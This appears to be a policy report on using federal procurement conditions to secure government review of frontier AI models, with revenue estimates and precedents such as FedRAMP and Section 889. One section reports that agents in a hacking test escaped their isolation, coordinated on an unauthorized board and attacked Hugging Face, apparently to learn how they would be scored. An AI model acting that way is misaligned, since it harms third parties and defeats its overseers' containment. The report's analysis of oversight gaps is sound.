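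To authorize a pass condition, Congress would have to provide for the standard and appeals, and specify whether a failure blocks one product, all of the developer's AI or all of the developer's federal contracts. If Congress left the scope of the block to the president, developers could still argue that it had not clearly authorized blocking all of their federal contracts.

Congress could also write the timetable into the law, for example by telling the FAR Council to issue a temporary rule within 90 days and take comments afterward. That would remove most of the doubt about class deviations.

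A statute that did not mention contracts could weaken the president's position. If Congress wrote CAISI into law and made its reviews voluntary, as one pending bill would, a developer could argue, as employers did in *Reich*, that Congress had protected its freedom to refuse and that the president could not use contracts to take that freedom away. To keep the option open, lawmakers would need to add that agencies may still make review a condition of sale.

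## How much leverage federal contracts give, and whom they miss

A developer can refuse even a lawful review condition if it is willing to give up its federal sales. For the largest developers, those sales appear to be a tiny share of revenue. The sales probably give the government enough leverage to get a model tested, particularly if testing doesn't delay its release, but not enough to hold back an important release for months.

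### What developers earn from federal agencies

The best-known federal AI awards are the Pentagon's summer 2025 agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Each company could receive up to $200 million over two years (Bowden, *Pentagon Awards Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI Contracts*, 2025). The Pentagon would pay the full amounts only if it exercised all of its options, according to Breaking Defense (2025).

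The developers have since grown so fast that these sums are very small relative to their revenue. In August 2026 a source told Reuters that Anthropic's run rate, meaning its recent revenue scaled up to a full year, had passed $65 billion. In September Axios, citing unnamed sources, put OpenAI's at nearly $70 billion. A $200 million agreement is about 0.3% of either figure, or half that if the money is spread over two years.

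Civilian agencies paid almost nothing at first. GSA (2025) announced that OpenAI was offering ChatGPT for $1 per agency under OneGov, a program in which GSA negotiates prices for the whole government. The newer prices below come from GSA's *Buy SI*, a price list updated on November 25, 2026.

| Developer | Pentagon agreement, 2025 | OneGov price, 2025 | OneGov price, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
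| **Anthropic** | Up to $200 million, since canceled | $1 | 40% off usage charges until January 2029 |
| **OpenAI** | Up to $200 million | $1 per agency | 50% off usage charges until December 2028 |
| **Google** | Up to $200 million | $0.47 per agency | $0.47 per agency until February 2027 |
| **xAI** | Up to $200 million | $0.42 per agency | $0.42 per agency until March 2027 |

The move to usage charges should make federal customers more valuable. But OpenAI's new deal has no minimum order, so agencies have not promised to spend anything. GSA says its AI agreements have given about 3.5 million federal employees access to AI tools. If every one of them used $20 worth of OpenAI's models a month, OpenAI would earn $840 million a year, about 1.2% of its run rate. The real figure will probably be much lower, because agencies split their business among several developers and many employees will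 rarely use the tools.

The clearest figure for a developer's government revenue comes from Anthropic. Contracts with government agencies bring in less than 1% of its annual revenue, according to the prospectus for its planned stock market listing, as reported in Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business*. If that refers to 2025, when the company had revenue of $4.59 billion, agencies paid it less than $46 million. Its five largest customers accounted for about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or roughly $1.7 billion each on average, Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* reported. Anthropic therefore has far more reason to worry about losing one of them than about losing its federal contracts.

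According to AllMind's summary of Anthropic's March court filings, the company had expected its public-sector business to grow to more than $500 million in annual recurring revenue in 2026, but cut that forecast to about $350 million after the government turned against it. Anthropic was suing over its losses, so it had reason to describe them as large, but even the original forecast is less than 1% of the run rate it reached by the end of July.

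Developers may still want federal work for reasons that current revenue doesn't reflect. Built In's *Why Are So Many Companies Selling AI Products to the U.S. Government* suggests that companies offered the near-free deals to gain a foothold before larger contracts came along. Tucker's *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Defense One, 2026) describes technology companies pitching ideas to keep getting federal contracts. They would probably not do this if they valued the contracts only for current revenue.

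### What a delay would cost

A developer deciding whether to accept a review condition has to compare its federal sales with the cost of the review, and the largest cost is likely to be delay. While a new model waits for approval, the developer can go on selling its older ones. It loses only the extra revenue that the new model would have brought in:

cost of delay = daily revenue × days of delay × percentage increase from the new model

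A developer with annual revenue of $65 billion takes in about $5.3 billion every 30 days. If the new model would have raised revenue by 3.7%, a 30-day delay costs about $200 million, as much as the whole Pentagon agreement. If the increase would have been larger, giving up the agreement costs less than accepting the delay.

| Delay | Cost if the model adds 5% to revenue | Cost if it adds 20% | Increase at which the delay costs $200 million |
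|---|---|---|---|
| **14 days** | $125 million | $499 million | 8.0% |
| **30 days** | $267 million | $1.07 billion | 3.7% |
| **90 days** | $801 million | $3.2 billion | 1.2% |

The 3.7% threshold is based on revenue, not profit. Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million on revenue of $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*. But if federal and private sales are about equally profitable, using profit would shrink both sides of the comparison by the same proportion and leave the threshold unchanged.

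Customers' behavior matters more. Some would wait a month for the new model, and the developer would get part of the money later. Others would switch to a competitor and might not come back. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), a close reading of the prospectus, Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter partly because its models had lost ground to rivals. A developer in that position would be especially reluctant to hold back its next model.

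The calculation also assumes that review delays a model's release, but often it need not. Developers test their own models for weeks before release, and CAISI could test them at the same time. The developer would then bear only the cost of some staff time and the risk of showing an unreleased model to outsiders. If it valued these at $5 million in total, even a modest federal business would be worth keeping, so an access condition run this way needs very little leverage.

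If contracts require models to pass the review, developers also face the risk of failing. Suppose a developer sees a one-in-five chance that CAISI will fail a model and hold it back for 90 days, and expects the model to add 20% to revenue. The delay would cost $3.2 billion, so the expected cost is about $640 million, more than three times the value of the Pentagon agreement. On these numbers, the developer would do better to refuse the condition and give up the federal work.

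A developer might still accept government review as a condition of federal contracts if it would have fixed the same problems without being told to. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* reported that Anthropic had delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns. The condition burdens a developer only if it causes a longer delay than the developer would have chosen.

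The government has the most leverage over companies that depend on federal revenue. A contractor with $100 million in revenue, $40 million of it federal, would probably agree to almost any review. But such a company is often a reseller, and the developer whose model it resells depends much less on federal revenue.

### What happened when Anthropic lost federal business

The Pentagon canceled its $200 million agreement with Anthropic, a frontier developer, in February 2026. Fortune (2026) judged that this was "not a huge blow" to a company expecting at least $18 billion in revenue that year.

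Anthropic's revenue rose from about $2.0 billion in the last quarter of 2025 to $4.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026. In the second quarter, the first full one after Trump ordered agencies to stop using its products, revenue rose 144% to $11.6 billion, and in the third it rose another 47% to $17.0 billion. The second- and third-quarter figures are in ABC Color's *Anthropic actualiza su folleto de salida a bolsa* (2026), and the earlier two come from subtracting reported totals.

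So a frontier developer can lose much of its federal business and still grow very quickly. How much the loss hurt Anthropic is harder to judge, because nobody knows how fast it would have grown otherwise. Its sales were already surging before the order, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Casts Cloud of Doubt Over Anthropic's AI Business* (2026). Claude Code, its programming assistant, was becoming popular with large companies at the same time. The dispute may also have won it some customers, since Claude became the most popular free app in Apple's US store a day later, according to a press report copied by LightSource.

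Judge Lin also blocked Trump's order after about a month, so the wider measures, which might have driven away private customers, never had their full effect. The growth figures are therefore decent evidence that losing federal contracts doesn't cripple a developer, but weak evidence about what a lasting and broader ban would do. The slower growth in the third quarter doesn't change this conclusion much, because the order had been blocked for months by then, and Mowshowitz attributes the slowdown to the quality of Anthropic's models and possibly to the season.

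In February, Anthropic gave up the agreement rather than drop two limits on military use, so the threat failed when the demand conflicted with something the company cared about. In May, it renegotiated its testing agreement with CAISI while much of the government was still trying to get rid of its products, as Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* pointed out. It evidently had reasons other than current federal sales to let CAISI test its models.

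The Pentagon could make its threat partly because it had other suppliers. It reached a new agreement with OpenAI just as it was pushing Anthropic out. If several leading developers refused the same condition, agencies would have to relax it or do without the best models.

The June export control order put much more money at risk than the Pentagon agreement did. Anthropic's sales were about $127 million a day that quarter, so the agreement was worth less than two days of sales. The order shut off Anthropic's two newest models for every customer. A commentator quoted by Fortune (2026) thought OpenAI might now hesitate before releasing its next model, for fear of losing billions in the same way. A contract condition cannot create that much pressure through federal sales alone.

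### Pressure through suppliers, contractors and other buyers

Federal contracts can affect a developer through companies it depends on. In 2025 Anthropic made 47% of its sales, about $2.16 billion, through the cloud services of Amazon and Google, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026). Both companies, like Microsoft, also sell cloud services to federal agencies. An agency could require its cloud supplier to offer it only models that CAISI has reviewed, and the supplier would then press the developer to cooperate.

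But most of that $2.16 billion came from private customers, whom a condition on federal purchases would not affect. To threaten the whole sum, the government would have to forbid its suppliers from doing any business with the developer. Hegseth announced something close to this in February, but the government later admitted that no statute allowed it. The cloud companies would also have reason to limit the pressure they apply, because they keep about 16 cents of every dollar of these sales, and Amazon and Google have invested tens of billions of dollars in Anthropic. They would probably urge the company to accept a quick test but help it fight a condition that might stop a release.

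Some developers belong to companies with large federal businesses. Google's AI deal brings in $0.47 per agency, but Google also supplies agencies with email and office software, at a 71% discount under an earlier OneGov deal, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration strikes deal with Google to use AI platform*. SpaceX, which owns xAI, said in its prospectus that strong relationships with government agencies are critical to its business, Mint reported. If a refusal by xAI put SpaceX's launch contracts at risk, the pressure to accept review would be very strong.

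It would also be hard to use. A rule that blocked rocket launches because a chatbot hadn't been tested would almost certainly need authority from Congress. The government also relies on SpaceX's rockets, so carrying out a threat to stop buying them would hurt the agencies that made it, and SpaceX might reasonably doubt that they would follow through.

Contractors extend the government's leverage. The software company Figma built AI features on Claude for products it sells to agencies. In May, it told investors that it might lose government sales if a ban on Anthropic continued and it could not find a suitable replacement, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Spat With US Emerges as Risk Factor for Figma, Others* (2026).

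Military contractors might be numerous enough to put pressure on a developer. Anthropic's chief financial officer, Krishna Rao, told the court in March that hundreds of millions of dollars of 2026 revenue from Pentagon work alone were at risk (The Standard, *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation*). He thought the company could lose 50% to 100% of its revenue from customers that depend on the Pentagon (Republic World, *Anthropic Executives Say Pentagon Blacklisting Could Hit Billions in Sales, Harm Reputation*). But the government had labeled Anthropic a security risk. A review clause that applied only to the tools a contractor uses on federal work would cost a developer less, since the contractor could keep using the model for everything else.

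A developer's reputation can suffer too. After the Pentagon's announcement, two financial firms refused to close deals with Anthropic worth a combined $80 million unless they could cancel at will, according to AllMind's summary. A bank might react similarly if CAISI announced that a model had failed a security test. It would have less reason to react if a developer had declined to be tested, especially if nobody published the refusal. Reputational pressure therefore depends on how much CAISI makes public.

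Other governments may adopt a federal condition almost automatically. OpenAI's and Anthropic's new OneGov prices are open to state, local and tribal governments, and GSA says the agreement with OpenAI includes its own AI terms. If GSA made review one of those terms, a city that bought ChatGPT through the agreement would presumably get a reviewed model without writing its own rule. A developer that refused review could then lose these customers too. Private companies might also copy the condition, though they usually can't find out what CAISI has tested.

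### What stays outside the condition

| Model | Product-level condition | Company-level condition |
|---|---|---|
| An older model that Veterans Affairs uses to summarize letters | Covered | Covered |
| The same developer's newest model, sold only to businesses | Not covered | Covered |
| A model that the developer uses only inside the company | Not covered | Covered in principle, if CAISI knows about it |
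| A model from a developer with no federal sales | Not covered | Not covered |
| A foreign open-weight model that a criminal downloads | Not covered | Not covered, though CAISI can test it |

A developer with no federal business has nothing to lose under any of the four kinds of condition. Meta is the most important company to watch, because it had not joined the five developers with CAISI agreements in May and is not on GSA's November price list, though it may still sell to agencies in other ways. A new developer could also decide that federal customers are not worth the trouble and sell only to businesses. A strict condition would make that choice more attractive, so the developers that most wanted to avoid review would be the most likely to leave the federal market.

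Federal contracts give the government even less leverage over Chinese developers. The Pentagon is already removing some Chinese-owned AI from its systems, and a company that cannot expect a federal contract will not change its behavior to win one.

Many of the strongest Chinese models are also open-weight. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that open models were about four months behind the frontier. If a pass condition leads an American developer to hold back a model that is good at breaking into hospital networks, a criminal might be able to download an open model that is nearly as good at it within about four months.

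Four months is still useful because hospitals could fix the flaws that the held-back model had found before attackers had anything comparable. But defenders need early access to the model during that time, and a contract condition alone does not give them that. If the developer spends 90 days of that time making its model safer and nobody uses the model to find flaws, hospitals will be little better prepared when the open one appears.

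Agencies could at least use CAISI's tests of open models to avoid buying products built on dangerous ones, but they could not stop anyone else from using those models. Similarly, if an American company released its model's weights, the government could refuse to buy from it afterward, but the company could not take back copies already downloaded.

For the newest capabilities, the most important gap is internal use. Developers use their models for research and programming before they sell them, and a company can run a powerful model for months without offering it to any customer. A product-level condition does not cover such a model, and a company-level condition could cover it only if CAISI learned that it existed.

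### Would a condition have covered the Hugging Face intrusion?

Between July 11 and July 13, 2026, AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16. Four days later, OpenAI found that agents it had been running in a test of hacking ability were probably responsible.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to find out how the test would be scored.

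OpenAI was a federal supplier at the time, with a Pentagon agreement and a OneGov deal, so the government had some leverage over it. It is unclear whether a review condition would have applied to what went wrong.

A product-level condition would not have directly affected the test, because OpenAI was not delivering anything to an agency when it ran it. If OpenAI had also been selling the same model to Veterans Affairs, CAISI would have examined it for that sale, but the condition would not have restricted what OpenAI did with the model in its own laboratory.

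A company-level access condition would have entitled CAISI to test the model, perhaps before July. But OpenAI had let CAISI review its models under a voluntary agreement since 2024, and the intrusion happened anyway. CAISI might have reported that the model was good at hacking, but OpenAI was running the test to measure exactly that, so the finding would probably not have surprised it. The isolation of the agents failed, and CAISI's reviews cover models, not the safety of a developer's own test systems.

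A pass condition would not have helped much more. It can stop a sale, or a release if the government makes the penalty large enough, but a developer has to test its model before anyone can decide whether it passes. A strict standard for cyberattacks might even lead developers to run more tests like this one, since each would want to know whether its model would pass before CAISI did.

A contract could have covered the intrusion if it had regulated the developer's conduct. The government could require a supplier to keep agents under test off the internet, monitor what they send one another, and let inspectors check both. Such a clause might have prevented the attack if OpenAI had followed it. Gillibrand's bill would have required only a report afterward. Its seven-day deadline for reporting worrying new behavior would have given OpenAI until about July 27, if counted from when the company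 identified its agents as the source. Hugging Face had disclosed the attack by then, but officials might have learned sooner who was behind it.

A federal agency can argue for a contract clause on how OpenAI runs its laboratory on the grounds that a company unable to contain its own AI agents is poorly suited to protect federal data. That argument is fairly strong for the Pentagon, but for most civilian purchases Congress would probably need to authorize such a clause. Congress could then apply the same requirement to developers that don't sell to the government.

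## What earlier contract conditions achieved

A developer that accepts a review condition to keep its federal sales might do only what the condition requires. The government has used contracts before to change how companies hire, protect data and choose equipment. The results range from a small but lasting change in hiring to a security form that agencies required for less than two years.

### Equal employment under Executive Order 11246

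President Lyndon Johnson signed Executive Order 11246 in September 1965. It prohibited federal contractors from discriminating by race, creed, color or national origin, and required them to take "affirmative action" to prevent it. Contractors had to put the same clause in their subcontracts, and a company that violated the order could lose its contract and its right to bid on others, according to the text published by the National Archives.

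Later, companies with at least 50 employees and a contract of $50,000 or more also had to compare the workforce at each of their workplaces with the qualified workers available nearby every year, and set goals for closing any gap. The condition applied to the whole company, so a retailer that sold uniforms to the army from one warehouse had to do this for each of its stores as well.

In *The Persistent Effect of Temporary Affirmative Action*, Miller (2017) measured the effects of affirmative action requirements for contractors, using the reports on race and occupation that large employers filed with the government from 1978 to 2004. His main estimates compared 36,030 workplaces that became contractors and later stopped with about 162,000 that never held a contract.

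Miller looked at when the share of Black employees changed at contractors' workplaces, because simply comparing contractors with other companies could mislead. A company that was already hiring more Black workers might find the order easier to obey and be more likely to bid. Before the first contract, the share of Black employees at these workplaces followed the same trend as elsewhere. It began to rise when the contract started, and five years later it was about 0.8 percentage points higher than it would otherwise have been, or about eight more Black employees at a workplace of 1,000 people.

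The share rose by about another 0.8 points in the five years after the contracts ended. The increase was no more persistent at companies that later won another contract than at those that didn't, so the companies were probably not just preparing for their next bid. Miller suggests that the order had pushed employers to invest in better ways of judging applicants, such as job tests and links with schools and employment agencies, and that they then had no reason to abandon them. He could not rule out other explanations, such as people preferring to work where they have colleagues of their own race.

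Kurtulus (2015), in *The Impact of Affirmative Action on the Employment of Minorities and Women*, used the same kind of filings and found that becoming a contractor raised Black workers' share of jobs by about a tenth as much as Miller estimated. She followed more than 100,000 companies between 1973 and 2003 and measured how their workforces changed as they gained or lost contracts, allowing for trends in each industry and region. The share of Black women rose by 0.041 percentage points and the share of Black men by 0.040, which together is less than one job in 1,000. She found no clear gain for Hispanic or Asian workers, and a small loss for white women.

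Miller thinks the different methods explain much of the gap. If a company keeps changing after its contract ends, researchers who then count it as a non-contractor will underestimate the effect, because contractors and non-contractors will look more alike. Kurtulus also found that the gains did not fall back when contracts ended, which supports Miller's explanation.

Enforcement may have mattered too. Kurtulus found that contractors' lead over other companies in employing Black women grew from 0.05 points in 1973 to 0.24 in 1983, then fell below its 1973 level later in the 1980s. Between 1979 and 1985, the office that enforced the order lost 10% of its staff and 20% of its budget, and under President Reagan it rarely punished anyone. Weaker enforcement could explain the decline, but the timing alone does not prove it.

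By the 2000s the effect seems to have disappeared. *Is Affirmative Action in Employment Still Effective in the 21st Century?* (Amano-Patiño, Aramburu and Contractor, 2022) matched contract records to the employment records of 19 states and found no increase in the share of Black workers at companies that became contractors between 2001 and 2014. It also compared contractors above and below the $50,000 threshold for a written plan, and found that the plan made no difference. Repeating Miller's method for 1990 to 2004 alone gave a smaller effect than his, so much of the effect he found probably came from earlier years.

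The researchers found no effect even at companies that started below target, which suggests that the result was not due to contractors having already met their goals. Amano-Patiño and colleagues reported that randomized audits did not help either. They concluded that companies were complying with the order as written, but in ways that did not affect whom they employed.

The order's penalties were real, but contractors were unlikely to face them. Officials reviewed about 1% of covered workplaces in 2004, a busy year. According to Miller, the government had debarred only 43 companies by 2001, although more than 500,000 had held contracts since 1972, and it later reinstated about 60% of the 43. About half of the 43 had refused to write a plan or hand over personnel data.

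Model review would be easier to enforce. Only a few companies train frontier models, so CAISI could check all of them. It is also simpler to tell whether a developer has handed over a model than whether an employer has made a "good faith" effort to recruit. But a developer could still satisfy an access condition by giving CAISI a model, then read the findings and change nothing.

Miller's results on persistence are more encouraging for supporters of review. If a condition led developers to build secure ways of sharing unreleased models, or better tests of their own, the developers might keep them after their federal contracts ended. CAISI's findings would not last as well, because it would need new access for each new model.

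The order survived a serious attempt by Reagan's administration to revoke it and lasted almost 60 years, until Trump revoked it on January 21, 2025, through *Ending Illegal Discrimination and Restoring Merit-Based Opportunity* (Federal Register, 2025). The Department of Labor's *Rescission of Executive Order 11246 Implementing Regulations* (2026) removed the detailed rules, effective October 26, 2026.

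Trump then used contracts to push companies the other way. His March 2026 order on diversity programs makes contractors certify that they avoid "racially discriminatory DEI activities" and open their records to inspection, according to Gibson Dunn's *New Executive Order Imposes DEI Certification Requirements on Federal Contractors and Subcontractors* (2026). A president who disliked model review could similarly replace a review clause with one that discouraged safeguards. GSA's March draft moved toward this by banning certain refusals.

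### Defense cybersecurity and the limits of self-certification

For years, many defense contractors fell short of their promises to protect the Pentagon's data. Since the end of 2017, those that handle sensitive but unclassified information have had to apply 110 security requirements written by NIST. The Pentagon mostly relied on contractors' own assurances that they complied. In 2019 its inspector general reported that contractors had not consistently applied even basic measures, such as strong passwords and multifactor authentication.

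Self-assessments can be very wrong. In 2021, a defense contractor called MORSECORP gave itself 104 points on a scale from −203 to 110. The following year, an outside consultant told the company that its real score was −142. According to the Justice Department, MORSECORP did not correct the score for almost a year, by which time it had received a subpoena. In March 2025, it paid $4.6 million to settle claims under the False Claims Act. Two months later, Raytheon and the company that had bought its cybersecurity business paid $8.4 million over similar allegations.

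Whistleblowers had started both cases. But the government recovered its money years after the false claims, and a settlement does not retrieve stolen data.

The Pentagon created the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) to check companies' cybersecurity before giving them contracts. The requirements began appearing in contracts on November 10, 2025, and NSF's *Is Your Supply Chain Ready for CMMC Level 2?* describes a rollout in four yearly phases. In the first phase, companies would still assess themselves. From November 2026, many would need a certificate from an accredited outside assessor. The Pentagon estimated that the assessment would cost a small company roughly $100,000 over three years, not counting the security measures.

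The plan required far more assessments than assessors had completed. Infonaligy's *Only 1,042 of 76,598 Companies Have CMMC Level 2 Certification* puts the number of companies that needed a certificate at 76,598, while CyberSheath, another security vendor, put it at 118,000. Summit 7's *There Are Enough CMMC Assessors, Contractors Just Aren’t Ready* (2026) reports that 1,717 organizations had a certificate by the end of June 2026, including a record 279 certified that month. At June's pace, certifying the rest of the 76,598 would take more than 22 years.

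Companies and consultants in the industry disagree about the cause. CyberSheath blamed a shortage of assessors, since there were only 83 assessment firms and they were booking six to nine months ahead. Trey Hodgkins, a consultant on federal technology sales, told ExecutiveGov that the Pentagon needed thousands of assessment firms to bring fees down. Summit 7, which also works in this market, argues that assessors had time to spare and that too few contractors were ready to be assessed. CyberSheath wrote when only 431 companies had certificates, so it and Summit 7 may each have been right at the time.

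On July 13, 2026, four months before the deadline, the Pentagon suspended the requirement for outside assessments. BDO's *CMMC Phase II Rollout Suspension* calls this a temporary pause, during which the Pentagon asked for comments on the program's future and its cost to small businesses. Contractors still had to promise to protect data, as they had before the program and as many had failed to do, but the Pentagon had postponed the main check on compliance. GAO has recommended that the Pentagon identify and plan for outside factors that could significantly affect the program, and the Pentagon agreed.

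A review condition need not produce a queue on that scale, because there are few frontier developers, but a badly drafted one could. Many companies in GSA's catalog sell products that run on the same few models, often with small adjustments. If each product needed its own confirmation from CAISI, reviewers would soon have a long queue and would keep testing nearly identical systems. A clause that required review of the underlying model would avoid most of this work.

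### Section 889 and conduct outside the contract

Congress took a blunter approach to Chinese telecom equipment. Section 889 of the 2019 defense authorization act has barred agencies from buying Huawei, ZTE, Hytera, Hikvision or Dahua products since August 2019. Since August 2020, it has also barred them from contracting with any company that uses those products as a substantial or essential part of any system, even one unrelated to federal work. For example, a company that sells Veterans Affairs software for summarizing letters cannot run its private customers' accounts on a network built around Huawei equipment.

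Like a company-level review condition, this rule makes a sale depend on what the company does outside that sale. But no outsider checks whether the company complies. The company makes a "reasonable inquiry" into its own equipment, with no audit required, and reports the result to the government. These reports show how many companies claim to have removed the equipment, but they don't measure how much was removed.

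Section 889's ban on use applies to the company that signs the contract but not to its subcontractors. The same limit would defeat the purpose of a review condition in many AI purchases. If a reseller signs the contract instead of the developer, the condition would apply only to the reseller, which has no frontier models of its own to submit for review.

The government expected compliance to cost contractors billions of dollars in the first year. Until August 2022, Congress allowed the head of an agency to grant a company a one-time waiver, but only if the company listed its banned equipment and presented a plan for removing it. The director of national intelligence could also grant waivers, and in August 2020 gave the Pentagon a short one so that it could keep buying low-risk goods.

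A similar waiver would suit model review. An agency that urgently needed a product could buy it, and the developer would have until a fixed date to arrange access with CAISI.

Section 889 also has the advantage that a company can compare its equipment with a list of five manufacturers. A pass condition for AI would lack this advantage because nobody has a comparable list of features that make a model too dangerous to sell.

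### FedRAMP and review before purchase

FedRAMP, the security approval program for cloud services that began in 2011, is much more like CAISI's work, because experts examine the product before agencies rely on it. An independent assessor, usually hired by the cloud company, tests the service against federal security requirements. Once one agency has approved the service, others can reuse the assessment instead of repeating the tests. A CAISI confirmation could spare agencies the same duplication.

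For years, companies complained mostly about the delay. Approval often took a year or more and could cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. A company also usually needed an agency to sponsor it, and small firms with no federal customers had difficulty finding one. OpenAI and Anthropic could sell through Microsoft and Amazon while they waited, but smaller developers may be less likely to get such a deal. If CAISI became a similar bottleneck, a review condition would favor the companies that already had agreements with it.

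In March 2025 GSA announced a reform called FedRAMP 20x, which replaces much of the paperwork with automated checks and lets companies apply without a sponsor. That summer GSA said its final reviews were taking about five weeks, down from more than a year. Most approvals that year still went through the older process, so faster handling of applications probably shortened the reviews more than 20x did.

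Even five weeks might be too long for some AI products. An agency may use the same cloud storage for a decade, but a developer can retire a model within months of releasing it. A five-week review would leave a gap like the one in the reseller example, unless CAISI received the new model before its release.

FedRAMP also led companies to treat the government as a separate market. Amazon and Microsoft run special cloud regions for government customers, partly to meet federal security rules. These regions protect federal data, but businesses on the standard service do not automatically get the same protection. A frontier developer could similarly add extra safeguards only to the version of its model that agencies use.

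FedRAMP started under an OMB policy, and Congress did not write it into law until December 2022. This history lends some support to advocates who want to begin model review with an executive order, because agencies had used FedRAMP for 11 years and knew its faults by the time lawmakers acted. But FedRAMP had support under both parties during that time, which model review does not yet have.

### The software attestation that OMB withdrew

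The condition for software companies was much shorter-lived. In May 2021, after hackers broke into federal agencies through a software supplier, President Biden ordered the government to set security standards for the software it buys. OMB turned the order into a policy in September 2022. The White House approved the policy's attestation form in March 2024, according to MeriTalk's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Requirements*. Companies used the form to attest that they followed certain practices from NIST's guide to secure software development.

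OMB withdrew the requirement on January 23, 2026. Its director called the process "unproven and burdensome" and argued that it rewarded compliance over real investment in security (Vought, 2026, *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security*). The government had taken almost three years after Biden's order to approve a form, and the requirement ended 22 months after that.

The government-wide attestation requirement was easy to remove. Crowell & Moring's *Software De-Simplified* (2026) explains that the administration had already dropped a directive to put the attestation into the Federal Acquisition Regulation. The requirement therefore depended on memoranda from the Office of Management and Budget, which a two-page memorandum was enough to cancel.

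The form was probably less of a burden than Vought claimed. SAFECode, a software industry group, did not find it especially onerous. In *Changing the Landscape for Software Security Attestation*, its executive director, Lipner, wrote that a company with a mature security program would almost certainly meet NIST's guidelines anyway. He was more concerned that the form covered only some of the recommended practices. But his account also supports part of Vought's criticism. If well-run companies were already doing what the form required, signing it changed little, and careless companies could sign it too.

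Vought let agencies keep using the form, so some suppliers may still face the requirement at one agency but not another. The same could happen to model review after a change of president. Veterans Affairs might keep asking for CAISI's confirmation while the Treasury stopped, and a developer would have less reason to cooperate with each agency that dropped out.

### What the successful conditions had in common

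Four features seem likely to decide whether a contract condition works: a clear standard, a check by someone other than the seller, a penalty that companies take seriously, and support in a statute. Only the equal employment order has good estimates of what companies did, so the table below can only suggest what helps. Its last two rows assume that a president imposes the review condition by executive order.

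| Condition | Clear standard | Outside check | Real penalty | Support in statute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Equal employment order** | Partly, since it asked for "good faith" efforts | About 1% of workplaces a year | Debarment, used very rarely | No specific statute |
| **Defense cybersecurity** | Yes, 110 requirements | Planned for many contractors, then suspended | Lost contracts and fraud suits | Partly, since Congress asked for a framework |
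| **Section 889** | Yes, five manufacturers | No | Loss of all federal contracts | Yes |
| **FedRAMP** | Yes | Yes | Loss of federal cloud sales | Since 2022 |
| **Software attestation** | Partly, a selection of practices | Rarely | Loss of federal software sales | No |
| **Access condition for AI** | Yes, if the clause defines access | Yes, CAISI | Weak for the largest developers | No |
| **Pass condition for AI** | Not yet | Yes, CAISI | Weak for the largest developers | No |

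This record makes the strongest case for an outside check. MORSECORP's own score was 246 points higher than the consultant's, and the company had an incentive to prefer its own. Model review would include an outside check from the start, as long as agencies relied on CAISI's confirmation and not on the developer's claims.

Clear standards are less reliable. Contractors under the equal employment order knew exactly what a written plan had to contain, but by the 2000s the plans had no measurable effect on hiring. An access condition would clearly require access but set no safety requirements. CAISI could reduce this problem by recording what developers did about its findings, so Congress could at least see whether the reviews led to changes.

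Contract conditions can apparently work even when penalties are rare. Although the government debarred almost nobody under the equal employment order, the order changed hiring for years, perhaps because many contractors could not risk losing federal sales. The largest frontier developers can take that risk more easily because they depend so little on those sales.

Putting a condition in statute mainly helps it last. Section 889 and FedRAMP are still in force, while Trump's administration ended the equal employment order and the software attestation without asking Congress. But a statute does not guarantee enforcement. Congress had told the Pentagon to develop a cybersecurity framework for its contractors, and the Pentagon still suspended the outside assessments. If Congress wrote an access condition into law, it would also have to pay for the reviewers and set a deadline for their work.

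## Whether the reviewing body can do the work

On roughly its present budget, CAISI could probably review each new model from the leading American developers once, which is most of what an access condition would require. It doesn't have the staff to follow every update. Its tests are also not yet reliable enough for a pass condition, under which the results would determine which companies may sell to the government.

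### Money and staff

Sources disagree about CAISI's budget because some count a loan. Congress gave the center up to $10 million for fiscal 2026, the amount given in AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. IFP, a think tank, adds half of a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, which pays for upgrades to federal agencies' technology. It counts half because the loan covered both fiscal 2025 and 2026. The total is $15 million a year, which Third Way also uses. Fiscal 2026 ended on September 30, so CAISI's current budget is probably closer to $10 million, unless it has found new money.

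Britain spends far more on the AI Security Institute, its counterpart to CAISI. AP puts CAISI's budget at about an eighth of the British institute's. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts CAISI's budget at $15 million and the British institute's at almost six times that. Both comparisons imply a British budget of $80 million to $90 million.

Transformer also reports that the British institute has more than three times CAISI's staff, but it doesn't give a headcount for either. IFP's cost model allows a rough guess. It uses about $350,000 a year for each post, including benefits and support, plus about 30% for other overhead, contractors and computing power. At that rate, $10 million pays for about 22 people and $15 million for about 33.

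CAISI's staff seem to be good. Transformer credits the center with some of the strongest technical talent in Washington, including Paul Christiano, who used to lead work on model alignment at OpenAI. The president's budget request for fiscal 2027 would raise the center's funding to $27 million, close to IFP's estimate for a minimal version of the center. But IFP thinks CAISI needs at least $84 million to do everything the administration has asked of it. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* estimates that an enlarged center would cost $67 million to $155 million a year, plus at least $155 million to set up.

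### Directors, publications and the White House

CAISI lost two directors in four months. The White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, in April, four days after he started. He had moved across the country and given up Anthropic shares to take the job, SecureWorld reported. Transformer attributes his removal partly to the administration's hostility toward Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*), and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head. The center still had no permanent director as of AP's November 8 story.

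Burns's removal could make hiring harder. Few people outside the leading developers know how to test frontier models, and experts may hesitate to give up well-paid jobs if the White House can reject them over a former employer.

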